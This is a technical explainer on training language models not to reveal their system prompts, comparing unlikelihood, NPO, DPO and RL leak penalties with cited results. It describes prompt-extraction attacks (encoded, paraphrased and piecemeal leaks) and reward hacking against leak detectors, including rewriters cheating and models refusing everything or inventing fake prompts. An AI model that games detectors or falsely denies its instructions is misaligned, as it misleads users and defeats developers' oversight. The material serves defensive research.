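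This extra movement damages a real model, because the parameters that make "Nell" improbable here also produce every other word the model writes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, studied the effect in machine unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain training data. They tried to make a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model forget part of TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Under gradient ascent alone, the model's general usefulness quickly dropped to zero and its answers turned into gibberish. The researchers call this catastrophic collapse.

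Forgetting also got worse after a brief improvement. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent did best at the sixth training step and then declined drastically, even with an added loss on the data the model was supposed to retain. Stopping early can help, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues found no pattern in when to stop.

Gradient ascent can make a model collapse into gibberish. The collapsed model would get a perfect score on a test that measured only leaks, because its output wouldn't contain the system prompt. Developers who use gradient ascent as a leak penalty should therefore also test the model's ordinary answers throughout training.

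Unlikelihood avoids the runaway push, but like gradient ascent, it doesn't specify what the model should write instead. Both losses raise the logits of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely alternative gains most. The penalty has worked if that alternative begins an apology, but if it is the same word without its capital letter, the prompt may still leak in a slightly different form.

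### Negative preference optimization

NPO keeps the aim of gradient ascent but weakens the push as the unwanted text becomes less likely. It compares the model in training with a reference model, a frozen copy from before training. Write *y* for the unwanted text, here the recited prompt, and *r* for the probability of *y* under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. The loss is

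$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

averaged over the training examples. The constant β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The gradient is the gradient of log *p* for the whole text, as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

$$W = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

At the start, *r* and the weight are both 1, so the first step is identical to gradient ascent. Once the unwanted text is a hundred times less likely than at the start, the weight is 0.02 with β = 1 and 0.77 with β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, NPO converges to gradient ascent.

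The loss can't go below zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits such a lower bound with preventing collapse. Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved a related result for a much simpler model, logistic regression on nearly unrelated examples. The parameters moved away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

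NPO also did clearly better on TOFU. A statistical test compared each model with one retrained without the forgotten authors, and a p-value above 0.05 counted as meaningful forgetting. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO passed. At 10%, only NPO combined with a loss on the retained data passed while keeping most of the model's usefulness.

These results only partly apply to system prompts. Unlearning removes text stored in the parameters during training, but a system prompt is supplied with every conversation. Training against one prompt could teach the model that those words are unlikely without changing how it treats another operator's prompt. The training set therefore needs many prompts, as it does for refusals. Unlearning also aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen the text, whereas Nell still has to obey her prompt and recommend Harbour pans.

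*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) points out that NPO doesn't require the developer to specify a replacement answer for the text it makes improbable. In the TOFU experiments, the combined version answered questions about forgotten authors with fluent but wrong sentences. If the same happened with system prompts, a customer who asked Nell for her instructions might get a convincing invented set. This would protect the operator's text but mislead the customer, much as a false denial does.

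Long prompts are also a problem, because *r* compares the probabilities of whole texts. Suppose training makes each token of a 1,000-token prompt just 5% less likely, so that a token at 0.99 falls to about 0.94. The probability of the full text then falls by a factor of about 10²². With β = 0.1, the NPO weight drops to about 0.012, and training on that example almost stops. Yet a model that always picks the most likely next token would still recite the whole prompt, and one that samples at random could easily produce a near-copy with a few dozen tokens changed. Dividing the logarithm of *r* by the length of the text would be one way to avoid this. DPO has the same problem because it also uses the probabilities of whole answers.

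### Preferring a safe answer to a leaking one

DPO supplies the replacement that NPO lacks by pairing each leaking answer with a safe one, such as an honest refusal. The loss depends on the log-ratio of each answer, which is the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. Write *d*_safe and *d*_leak for the two log-ratios and σ for the function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

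$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{leak}})\big)$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so very different models can have the same loss. Suppose that before training the safe answer has probability 0.10 and the leaking answer has probability 0.36, and that β is 0.1.

| | Log-ratios (safe, leaking) | DPO loss | Safe answer | Leaking answer | All other answers |
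|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0, 0 | 0.693 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Outcome A | +2, −8 | 0.313 | 0.74 | 0.0001 | 0.26 |
| Outcome B | −5, −15 | 0.313 | 0.0007 | 0.0000001 | 0.999 |

The model usually gives the safe answer in outcome A but almost never in outcome B, where that answer has become about 150 times less likely than before. The loss is 0.313 in both outcomes because the log-ratios differ by 10 in each. Nearly all the probability in outcome B has moved to answers that the training pair doesn't contain. Some of these may be good refusals in other words, but others may be paraphrases or translations of the prompt. If both answers had started far less likely than in this example, log-ratios of +12 and +2 would also be possible. The loss would again be 0.313, although the leaking answer would have become seven times more likely.

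Two studies from 2025 examined this behaviour, though neither concerned secrecy. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 1% of a general preference dataset for 100 rounds, to make the effects easy to see. DPO lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers. They attribute this to the loss, which a model can minimise by reducing the rejected answer's probability to zero, whatever happens to the preferred one.

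*Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives how each answer's probability changes after one small training step. The step guarantees only that the preferred answer gains relative to the rejected one. The preferred answer can still become less likely if changing the parameters to favour it would also favour the rejected answer, which tends to happen when the two are similar. A partial answer such as "I only recommend Harbour pans" shares much of its wording with the line in Nell's prompt, so a training pair that prefers it to a recital is probably riskier than one that prefers a plain refusal.

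Jian and colleagues also looked at where the lost probability goes. They asked another small Qwen model for 11 × 12, sampled 500 answers, and trained it to prefer five correct answers to five incorrect ones, leaving its most likely answer out of the rejected set. The correct answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, but the answer that had been most likely before training also gained probability, although nothing in the training preferred it. Similarly, a model trained not to reveal its system prompt could stop giving the leaking answer in the training pair and switch to another leak that was already likely. Developers should therefore take the rejected answers from the model's own most frequent leaks and refresh them as the model changes.

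One remedy is to add the cross-entropy loss on the safe answer, weighted by α, to the DPO loss. When the safe answer is a refusal, this combines refusal training with a direct penalty on the leak. In the toy comparison by Cho and colleagues, an α of 0.01 or 0.1 did not fix the problem, 1 worked well, and 10 moved the model far from the reference. In their Qwen run with α at 1, the probability of the preferred answers approached 100%. If the training set were full of refusals, that would be a warning sign of over-refusal.

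Cho and colleagues propose Bounded DPO (BDPO), which keeps the structure of DPO but replaces the trained model's probability for the rejected answer with a mixture of the trained and reference models' probabilities. An equal mixture can never fall below half the original probability, so once a leak is rare, making it rarer barely lowers the loss. For the table above, the BDPO loss is 0.693 before training, 0.57 for outcome A and 0.93 for outcome B, so the bad outcome now scores worse than no training. Cho and colleagues prove that with this equal mixture the preferred answer keeps at least half its original probability if there is a single training pair and every step lowers the loss. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly in practice.

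BDPO did slightly better than DPO on general tests. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model has followed each of 541 instructions, the small Qwen model scored 27.15 with BDPO, 25.95 with DPO plus cross-entropy and 25.25 with DPO. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.28, 73.53 and 72.73, respectively. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, so part of these gaps could be due to chance.

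For preventing leaks, BDPO has a drawback that general tests wouldn't show. Once the leaking answer is rare, BDPO's direct downward push on it fades, and any further reduction has to come from raising the probability of the safe answer. Even if training lowers the probability of a leak from 0.36 to 0.0036 per attempt, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would still succeed about 30% of the time.

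Jian and colleagues propose a different remedy. They combine DPO and supervised fine-tuning in a single optimisation problem and add a term that encourages the preferred answer's probability to rise in absolute terms. They report better reasoning accuracy than with standard DPO. Either remedy seems preferable to plain DPO for training against leaks, mainly because plain DPO can so easily make the safe answer less likely while the loss still improves. A developer can also detect this problem by tracking the safe answer's probability separately instead of relying on the loss.

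### Which words to penalise

A penalty on every word of the system prompt also hits words such as "you", "are" and "the", which reveal nothing and which most refusals need. Making them improbable after an extraction attempt would damage the model's grammar without protecting anything. The developer can give each token a weight *w*, and set it to zero for words that should be exempt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{t} w_t\log(1-p_t)$$

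*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) gives a general form of unlikelihood that includes a weight on each word's penalty. In one experiment, the weight depended on how much more often the model used a word than people did, which reduced the overuse of common words.

For system prompts, the simplest mask is a list of frequent words, but this would exempt "never" and "only" from the penalty, and those words carry most of the meaning in Nell's rules. It might be better to compare each word's probability with and without the system prompt in the context. After "You", the word "are" is likely either way, so copying it reveals almost nothing, while "Nell" is likely only when the model has the prompt. The comparison would also keep the penalty on "Never" at the start of Nell's third sentence, because nothing outside the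 prompt makes that word likely there. Computing the second probability requires an extra pass through the model for each example.

The penalty also has to depend on what the user asked. Nell must be able to say "Harbour" to a customer who wants a pan. *Understanding by Understanding Not* (2021) used unlikelihood to teach BERT, an early language model, about negation. It paired each sentence containing a penalised word with another sentence that showed why the word was wrong. Penalising words without this context performed poorly. For a system prompt, the extraction attempt can provide the context, and training can also include harmless requests where the same words carry no penalty.

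Penalising runs of words instead of single words solves part of the problem, because one matching word is often a coincidence but five or six in the same order rarely are. *Diverse Keyphrase Generation with Neural Unlikelihood Training* (2020) penalised single tokens, specifically words from the source document that had already appeared in the output. It aimed to stop a model that writes keyphrases from repeatedly copying the same words. Word order hardly matters for that purpose, but it does matter when a model recites its prompt.

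The closest precedent for a leak penalty is another experiment by Li, Roller and colleagues. Chatbots of the time copied too much from their context, such as a description of their persona or a passage from Wikipedia. During training, they had the model write its own replies and applied the unlikelihood loss to every token in a sequence that already appeared in the context.

On ConvAI2, a set of conversations with assigned personas, 11.3% of the word sequences in the ordinary model's replies came from the context. Penalizing both copying and self-repetition cut this to 3.5%, and the model predicted human replies about as well as before. On Wizard of Wikipedia, where replies draw on a supplied passage, the copying penalty alone lowered the share from 44.1% to 22.9%, compared with 16.0% in human replies. Word overlap with the human replies fell slightly, from 0.368 to 0.346.

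These results show that training can reduce copying from the context without ruining the model, which is the main requirement for a leak penalty. But the aim was to reduce copying to roughly human levels, whereas an operator wants the model to almost never recite its system prompt. Also, nobody in these conversations was trying to make the model copy, and the models were far smaller than current ones.

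A penalty on five-word runs can miss two kinds of leak. A short secret such as KESTREL-42 may appear without forming a five-word run, so it needs its own penalty. A leak that changes the text also contains few matching runs. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that blocked any output sharing five consecutive words with the prompt. It cut the success of their usual attack to 0% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Vicuna model. When they had the model transform its output in a way the attacker could reverse, the filter often failed, especially on models that were good at following such instructions. There is no reason to expect a penalty based on the same runs to reduce those leaks, unless the training included transformed copies and marked them as leaks too.

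The ordinary loss should also mask the system prompt, because computing cross-entropy over the whole conversation trains the model to predict system prompts. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that computing the loss only on responses, rather than on instructions too, lowered the rate at which near-verbatim instructions from the fine-tuning set could later be extracted. This held for every combination of model and data, but the risk remained. Although the result concerns text stored in the parameters, not text in the context, leaving the prompt out of the likelihood term has no downside.

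### Covering every position

A model can learn to avoid the beginning of its prompt but remain just as likely to recite the rest once it has started. Suppose training lowers the copy probability of "You" from 0.9 to 0.009 and leaves "are" at 0.8 and "Nell" at 0.5. The probability of reciting all three words falls a hundredfold, from 0.36 to 0.0036. But if an attacker gets the first word into place, for example by including it in the message, the model continues with the other two with probability 0.4, the same as before training.

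When only the first word's probability falls a hundredfold, the unlikelihood penalty drops only from 4.61 to 2.31, because "are" and "Nell" still contribute as much as before. NPO and DPO depend on the probability of the whole recital, so a hundredfold reduction counts the same whether it comes from the first word or from all three. They also shrink the gradient on every word at once. With β = 1, the NPO weight is down to 0.02 even though the probabilities of "are" and "Nell" have not changed. Gradient ascent keeps lowering the probability of all three words, but for the reasons given above it never stops.

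Unlikelihood training isn't enough on its own to prevent leaks. Welleck and colleagues point out that their token-level loss covers only openings that occur in the training data. If the training answers always start with the prompt's first word, the model isn't trained on answers that start in the middle of the prompt or recite it after a friendly sentence.

The developer can instead cut each system prompt at a random point, put the words before the cut in the user's message or at the start of the answer, and penalize only the words after it. With NPO or DPO, the unwanted answer should then contain only the words after the cut, so that the model can't reduce the loss just by making the opening less likely. For DPO, the safe answer would stop at the cut and decline to continue. Harmless examples need to be cut the same way, but with the model trained to continue them, since a user who pastes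 half of a public recipe may reasonably want the rest.

Another option is to train on text the model generates. Welleck and colleagues had the model continue a text and penalised runs of words it had already used. Fine-tuning this way substantially reduced repetition in under 1,500 updates. A developer could run extraction attempts against the current model and penalise whatever it copies from the system prompt, wherever in the answer the copying starts. The training would then adapt as the model's leaks change, but generating answers during training is slow, and the method finds only leaks that the chosen attempts provoke.

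Research on models without such training gives another reason to cover later positions. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, found that early in an answer to an extraction attempt, the model's attention moved away from a written instruction not to reveal the prompt and towards the attacker's message. If a trained defence also depends on the model attending to such an instruction, it may weaken in the same way after the first few words. Nobody appears to have checked this for models trained with a leak penalty.

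### What researchers have trained instead

Recent work on system prompts has mostly left the model's parameters unchanged. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reviews defences that screen the user's message, check the output or change how the service represents the prompt. None of the defences it reviews trains a leak penalty into the model, and its own defence trains separate classifiers to spot suspicious messages. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) tests added instructions and an output filter. *PSM* minimises a leak score by searching for better text to append to the prompt. *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?* (2024) suggested combining such defences with alignment training, but left that to later work.

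Yang and colleagues compared seven defences, none of which changes the model's weights. Two of them replace the written prompt with learned vectors, and one of these, SysVec, uses a training objective taken from DPO.

*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) used DPO for a related goal, training models to obey their system prompts. Its data included nearly 10,000 preference pairs about following an operator's rules. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model followed system prompts better than GPT-4o-mini on all of the paper's benchmarks. This training might help a model obey a prompt that asks for secrecy, but it was meant to improve obedience in general.

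*Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) is closer in form to training for prompt confidentiality, because the forbidden words are in the context. The system prompt names a subject to avoid, and DPO trains the model not to mention it. The training used a fairly large β of 0.5 to keep the model otherwise close to its starting point. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reduced the task to a single forbidden word, "purple", and had ChatGPT write one answer with the word and one without it for each question. A developer could build pairs for system prompts just as easily, with one answer that recites the prompt and one that honestly refuses to. But the forbidden content in these papers is a fixed word or a named subject, while a confidential prompt may run to thousands of words that the model has to keep using.

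Nobody seems to have tried this, partly because of the cost. Li and colleagues, in their 2026 work on agents, call training-time defences expensive and test an added instruction instead. Yang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a platform's model for one application could make it worse for the many others it usually serves. They also show that instructions are not enough. Of 1,200 public applications on six platforms, more than 80% leaked their system prompts, and about 52% of the developers whose applications leaked had included an instruction against it.

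The argument from shared models is convincing against training a separate model for each operator. It is weaker against adding a leak penalty once, during the general training of a model that every operator then uses, which is how OpenAI trained in the instruction hierarchy. A company that did this would still have to show that the penalty has a benefit beyond refusal training on the same examples. A direct comparison on a small open model would take fairly little compute.

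## Penalising leaks through a reinforcement-learning reward

The losses described so far act on particular words, so the developer has to supply the text that training should make unlikely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer, and a detector scores how much the whole answer reveals. The higher the score, the lower the reward, and training makes low-reward answers rarer. Training uses only the detector's score, so the detector can be a text search, a classifier or another language model. In principle, such a reward can penalise even a translation that shares no words with the system prompt.

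Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with rewards, using short programs to check its answers. This works well for detecting a leaked PIN but poorly for a paraphrased rule. Researchers have built more flexible detectors for other secrets, such as personal facts in emails and company figures in search queries, but how well those would protect a system prompt is partly guesswork.

### From a score to a change in the model

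Write *R*_task(*y*) for the usefulness of an answer *y* and *R*_leak(*y*) for its leak score. The reward is *R*(*y*) = *R*_task(*y*) − λ*R*_leak(*y*), where the penalty weight λ sets how much a leak counts. A policy-gradient method then changes the parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[(R(y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid s,u)\big]$$

The gradient on the right is the change that would make the answer more likely. The baseline *b* is typically the average reward for a group of answers to the same message. The update makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

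Suppose a customer asks in one message for a frying pan and for Nell's instructions, and the model writes four answers. An answer gets a task score of 1 if it recommends a pan, and λ is 1. The last two columns show each reward minus the group's average, first with a detector that matches words and then with a judge that detects paraphrases.

| Answer | Task score | Word matching | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
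| Recommends a pan, declines to share instructions | 1 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| Refuses the whole message | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Recommends a pan, copies the prompt | 1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Recommends a pan, paraphrases the prompt | 1 | +0.5 | −0.25 |

Word matching gives the paraphrase the same reward as the honest answer, so training makes both more likely. With the judge, only the honest answer gets an above-average reward.

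The model learns nothing from a group in which every answer has the same reward. If the model leaks in 1% of its answers to some attack, only 7.7% of groups of eight contain a leak, and at a leak rate of 0.1%, only 0.8% do. The penalty therefore has less effect as leaks become rare, even though a patient attacker can still find them. Training on attacks that still work keeps leaks frequent enough to learn from. The penalty also has no effect if every answer in a group leaks equally, because it cancels out when the answers are compared, so a very leaky model may need some refusal training first.

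### Making helpfulness conditional on secrecy

An agent that drafts a message for its user may have read things about other people that the recipient shouldn't learn. Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PrivAct*, trained small models to leave such facts out. Each training case lists the sensitive facts, and a judge model decides for each one whether the message reveals it. Write *L* for the share of facts revealed and *H* for helpfulness, both between 0 and 1. A message that reveals nothing earns

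$$R_{\text{safe}} = H^{\beta} + b_2\,(1-H^{\beta})$$

and a message that reveals anything earns

$$R_{\text{unsafe}} = -\min\big(1,\; b_1 + H^{\beta} + L^{\alpha}\big)$$

Cheng and colleagues set α to 0.5 and β to 2, and the results below use *b*₁ = 0. Because α is less than 1, small leaks are penalised heavily. Revealing 4% of the facts brings a penalty of 0.2 instead of 0.04. When a message leaks, being more helpful lowers its reward, so the model can't make up for a small leak by being more useful. The constant *b*₂ is the reward for a useless message that reveals nothing.

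PrivAct uses this reward to build preference pairs for DPO instead of using it in a policy gradient. One model drafts the message, a second criticises the draft and a third rewrites it. Rewrites that score at least 0.5 are labelled preferred and the others rejected, and DPO then trains the third model on pairs of the two. Every leaking message has a negative reward and is rejected, so the size of the penalty doesn't affect these pairs. It matters only for the second model, whose criticisms are each scored by the average reward of the rewrites that follow.

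The constant *b*₂ has a larger effect because it determines which safe messages count as preferred. The judge rates helpfulness on four levels, so the formula gives the lowest rating that qualifies. The table shows this rating alongside the measured results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 99 test cases, with ten messages for each. A message counts as a leak if it reveals any sensitive fact.

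| *b*₂ | Lowest helpfulness rating that qualifies | Leak rate | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | n/a | 9.7% | 0.710 |
| 0 | Excellent | 12.1% | 0.822 |
| 0.3 | Good | 9.6% | 0.775 |
| 0.45 | Unsatisfactory | 6.3% | 0.737 |
| 0.5 | Poor | 4.5% | 0.638 |

When *b*₂ is 0, the rejected messages in the training pairs include safe ones that are only good, as well as ones that leak, and the trained model leaked slightly more than the original model. When *b*₂ is 0.5, a completely useless message counts as preferred if it reveals nothing, and the trained model was less helpful than the original. With *b*₂ at 0.45, the trained model leaked less and was more helpful than the original, but at least one of its ten messages still leaked in 32.3% of cases, down from 41.4%.

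PrivAct's headline reduction in leakage, 12.32 percentage points, is the difference between a trained Mistral model, which leaked 11.4% of the time, and a rival defence, which leaked 23.7% of the time. The untrained model leaked 20.0% of the time, so the reduction from that baseline was smaller, at about 8.6 points.

The helpfulness scores for that Mistral model also depend heavily on the judge. With the paper's usual judge, a small Mistral model, the score rose from 0.838 to 0.863 after training. With GPT-4o judging the same outputs, it fell from 0.708 to 0.472. Cheng and colleagues describe the two judges' results as consistent, which is fair for leakage in this case but not for helpfulness. The training may have taught the model to write messages that a small judge scores highly.

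A developer could adapt the design by treating each confidential rule in a system prompt as one sensitive fact, so that paraphrasing even one rule would make the reward negative. But Nell reveals something about her instructions whenever she recommends a Harbour pan, so the operator would have to mark which rules count as confidential.

### Scoring a series of outputs

An observer can sometimes piece together a secret from outputs that each look harmless. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer research questions by combining a company's private documents with web searches. Anyone who sees the search queries, such as the search provider, may be able to infer what the documents say. In one example, an agent searches twice for a retailer's traffic growth in 2020. It then uses 15%, a figure from a private document, in a search on a different subject. Together,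 the queries suggest that the retailer's traffic grew by 15%.

Gurung and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter classifier to estimate the probability of a leak from the queries and the private facts, because running a large judge model throughout training would have been too expensive. They trained the classifier on 26,734 examples in which a large model, StepFun-3.5-Flash, had tried to recover private facts from a list of queries, along with a record of whether it succeeded.

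Each new batch of queries can be penalised in two ways. If the batch leaks on its own, the penalty is the amount by which its leak probability exceeds 0.5. If it completes a leak that earlier queries began, the penalty is the amount by which it raises the leak probability of the recent history, counting only the part of the rise above 0.5. The reward falls by the larger of the two penalties. For example, a batch that has a leak probability of 0.3 on its own but raises the history's from 0.4 to 0.9 loses 0.4. If the history had already been at 0.9 and stayed there, the same batch would lose nothing. The penalty therefore falls on the step that gave the information away, which helps because a run often includes more than 30 calls to the model.

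The results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct are strong:

| Version | Tasks solved completely | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Original model with a privacy instruction | not given here | 25.5% |
| Trained for the task only | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained with the leak penalty | 58.1% | 6.5% |

Training for the task alone made the agent search more and leak more. The penalty removed most of the leakage with almost no loss of accuracy. In a test on 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7, which had no part in training the classifier, found more leaks overall but ranked the versions in the same order. Its leak rates were 52.0% for the original model, 75.7% after task training and 14.3% with the penalty. The agent trained with the penalty still searched more than the original model, making 5.1 web queries per task compared with 3.8, but it named the company in 16.8% of them instead of 42.9%.

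This is good evidence that a leak penalty can work without making a model useless. However, the observer in these tests only watched, and nobody wrote messages designed to make the agent leak. The most useful idea for system prompts is probably to score the whole conversation. An attacker could ask Nell about one rule at a time, and a detector that saw each answer separately might miss how much they reveal together.

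### Keyword detectors

Under contextual integrity, whether a fact is appropriate to share depends on who shares it, with whom and in what situation. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, used reinforcement learning to train models to reason about this. The synthetic dataset had 729 examples, with lists of details the model may and may not disclose. Lan reports that the trained models made far fewer inappropriate disclosures and remained about as useful. The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, the benchmark that supplied PrivAct's test cases.

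With lists like these, a program can compute a simple reward by adding points for each permitted detail in an answer and deducting points for each forbidden one. In Nell's case, "Harbour" might be permitted and the reference code forbidden. A developer can see exactly why an answer lost points, but the program would miss a paraphrase and might penalise a harmless use of a listed word.

A poorly chosen keyword penalty may have very little effect. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) put hints for solving a task in the system prompt during training. The hints came from a stronger model's successful attempts, and the aim was to train a model that could later solve the task without them. To discourage the model from mentioning the hints, the researchers deducted 0.1 from the reward each time it used one of ten expressions, such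 as "hint", "secret" or "privileged information".

The penalty did not noticeably affect task performance, but it only modestly reduced the share of runs containing a flagged expression. That share still rose during training for all three kinds of hint.

One reason may be that the penalty was small relative to the task reward. Task rewards ranged from −1 to 1, so a successful run that mentioned a hint once could still score far above a failed one. If every run in a group mentioned a hint once, the deduction would cancel out when the runs were compared. Using the hints also helped the model succeed, which may have made it more likely to talk about them.

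The detector had a more basic flaw as a test of secrecy. It looked for words about the hints and ignored their content, so a model could have recited a whole hint without losing any reward. Penaloza and colleagues were trying to transfer a skill, not to resist an attacker, so their result is weak evidence about better detectors. It is still a good reason to track the leak rate during training instead of assuming that a penalty works.

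### Measuring how much easier the secret is to guess

Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, trained a model to rewrite reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics, so that other models could solve them more easily. The rewriter earned a reward when the other model got the right answer, so it could cheat by including the answer in the problem. They penalised leaked answers to prevent this cheating, rather than to keep the answers secret, and used a detector that doesn't depend on matching words.

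The detector uses perplexity, which is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss per token. A lower perplexity means that a text is easier to predict. A separate model measures the perplexity of the correct answer *a*, first after reading the original problem *x* and then after reading the rewritten problem *x′*. The rewriter loses 1 point, the whole reward for a correct solution, if

$$\frac{\text{PPL}(a\mid x)}{\text{PPL}(a\mid x')} > 5$$

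apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For one problem whose answer is 7, Zhou and colleagues tried three paraphrased ways of leaking the answer, and the ratio was well above 5 each time. For a harmless rewording of "What is 1+1?", it was 1.17. This shows that the method can catch paraphrases, but one problem is too little to tell how reliably.

The penalty also improved the rewriter. The smallest solver scored 61.6% on GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems, with the penalty and 59.4% without it. Without the penalty, accuracy on validation problems rose early and then declined, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to cheating.

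A developer could apply this test to a system prompt by measuring how much easier the prompt becomes for a separate model to predict once that model has read the answer. Words that are easy to guess anyway, such as "You are", would barely change the ratio, so the test would avoid much of ROUGE-L's problem with common words.

Long prompts would need a different threshold or a different unit. Suppose a prompt has a perplexity of 20, and an answer makes a typical tenth of the prompt's tokens certain but the rest no easier to predict. The perplexity of the whole prompt falls only to about 15, a ratio of 1.35. An attacker could learn several important rules this way without triggering a threshold of 5. Scoring each rule separately would solve most of this problem.

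### Earning the reward without keeping the secret

Reinforcement learning favours whichever answers earn the most reward, including those that exploit a weakness in the detector. The risk is greatest when leaking also raises the task score, as it did for the rewriter. Reciting a system prompt doesn't help with ordinary tasks, but a helpfulness judge that scores only whether the model did what the user wanted may reward it. For an extraction attack, the task score should therefore cover only the legitimate part of the message, such as the question about a frying pan.

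A paraphrased leak can evade any detector that matches words. A judge that checks each confidential rule separately is a reasonable remedy, and the perplexity test is another that takes less compute. Both need a minimum threshold based on what ordinary use reveals.

Encoded leaks are harder to detect. If an attacker asks for the prompt in an encoded form and the model complies, a keyword search will find nothing, and a small judge model may not be able to decode the output. The detector can undo simple transformations before it scores an answer. A more general approach would adapt the adversary from MosaicLeaks. A capable model would read the output and try to reconstruct the system prompt, and the leak score would depend on how well it did. This would take more compute and would still miss any encoding that the capable model couldn't decode.

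A model that refuses every request gets a perfect leak score without having to fool the detector. The PrivAct result with *b*₂ at 0.5 shows what can happen when the reward counts safe but useless answers as successes. The remedy, as in refusal training, is to include harmless requests that resemble attacks and, on those requests, reward the model only for proper answers.

A leak detector also gives an honest refusal the same score as a false claim that no instructions exist, because neither reveals anything. An invented system prompt might even earn more reward than a refusal if the helpfulness judge wrongly scores it as a full answer. A separate honesty check could deduct reward for false denials and invented prompts.

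A model can also learn to leak in ways that the judge used in training misses. Evaluating the model with a different judge, as Gurung and colleagues did, will reveal some of these leaks. Developers can also collect outputs from the partly trained model, have a stronger judge or a person label them, and retrain the original judge on the leaks it missed.

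## Balancing the leak penalty against the task loss

A leak penalty on its own gives a model no reason to stay useful, so a developer would add it to the task loss. A third term can limit how far training moves the model from its starting point:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{leak}} + \mu\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

The task loss is the cross-entropy on good answers, including any target refusals. The leak term can be any of the penalties on copied words described earlier, averaged over all training examples. The penalty is zero for examples without an extraction attempt. With λ at 0.5, a fall of 1 in the leak term offsets a rise of up to 0.5 in the task loss.

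The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the trained model's answers differ from those of the reference model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid s,u)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid s,u)}\right]$$

The divergence between the trained model and the reference model is zero when both give every answer the same probability. If the trained model almost always gives a refusal that had a probability of 0.1 under the reference model, the divergence for that message is about log 10, or 2.3. The number μ sets the weight of the divergence.

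On extraction attempts, the KL term works against the leak penalty because it keeps the model close to a reference model that leaks. It makes more sense to compute the term on ordinary conversations, where it protects abilities that the task examples don't cover. Even there, it is a poor safeguard against over-refusal. If training turned 1% of ordinary conversations into refusals, with a divergence of 5 each, and left the rest unchanged, the average divergence would be only 0.05.

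### What λ and the share of attacks do

In a hypothetical training run, 2% of the examples are extraction attempts. The mean penalty on those attempts is 2.3, which is the unlikelihood penalty for one word with a copy probability of 0.9. The task loss is 1.2 and the penalty weight λ is 0.5. The penalty adds 0.02 × 2.3 × 0.5 = 0.023 to the average loss, or about 2% of the total.

| λ | Share of attacks | Added to the loss | Batches of 32 with no attack |
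|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.023 | 52% |
| 5 | 2% | 0.23 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.23 | 0.08% |

Raising the leak penalty's weight λ tenfold and raising the share of attacks tenfold add the same amount to the average loss, but they affect training differently. With a high λ and few attacks, half of the training steps include no leak penalty and the others penalize leaks heavily. With more attacks, the penalty is spread more evenly across steps and the model trains on more varied attempts, but fewer examples remain for ordinary work.

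The size of the penalty also depends on how it is averaged. If the developer's code averages it over the extraction attempts alone, the same λ adds 1.15, fifty times as much. A value of λ from someone else's work is therefore of little use without the averaging rule.

A term that makes up 2% of the loss can have more or less than 2% of the influence on training, because training follows the gradient, which depends on how quickly each term changes as the parameters change, not on the term's size. For example, language is partly unpredictable, so even a model with the lowest task loss it can reach has a loss well above zero, but its average task gradient is zero.

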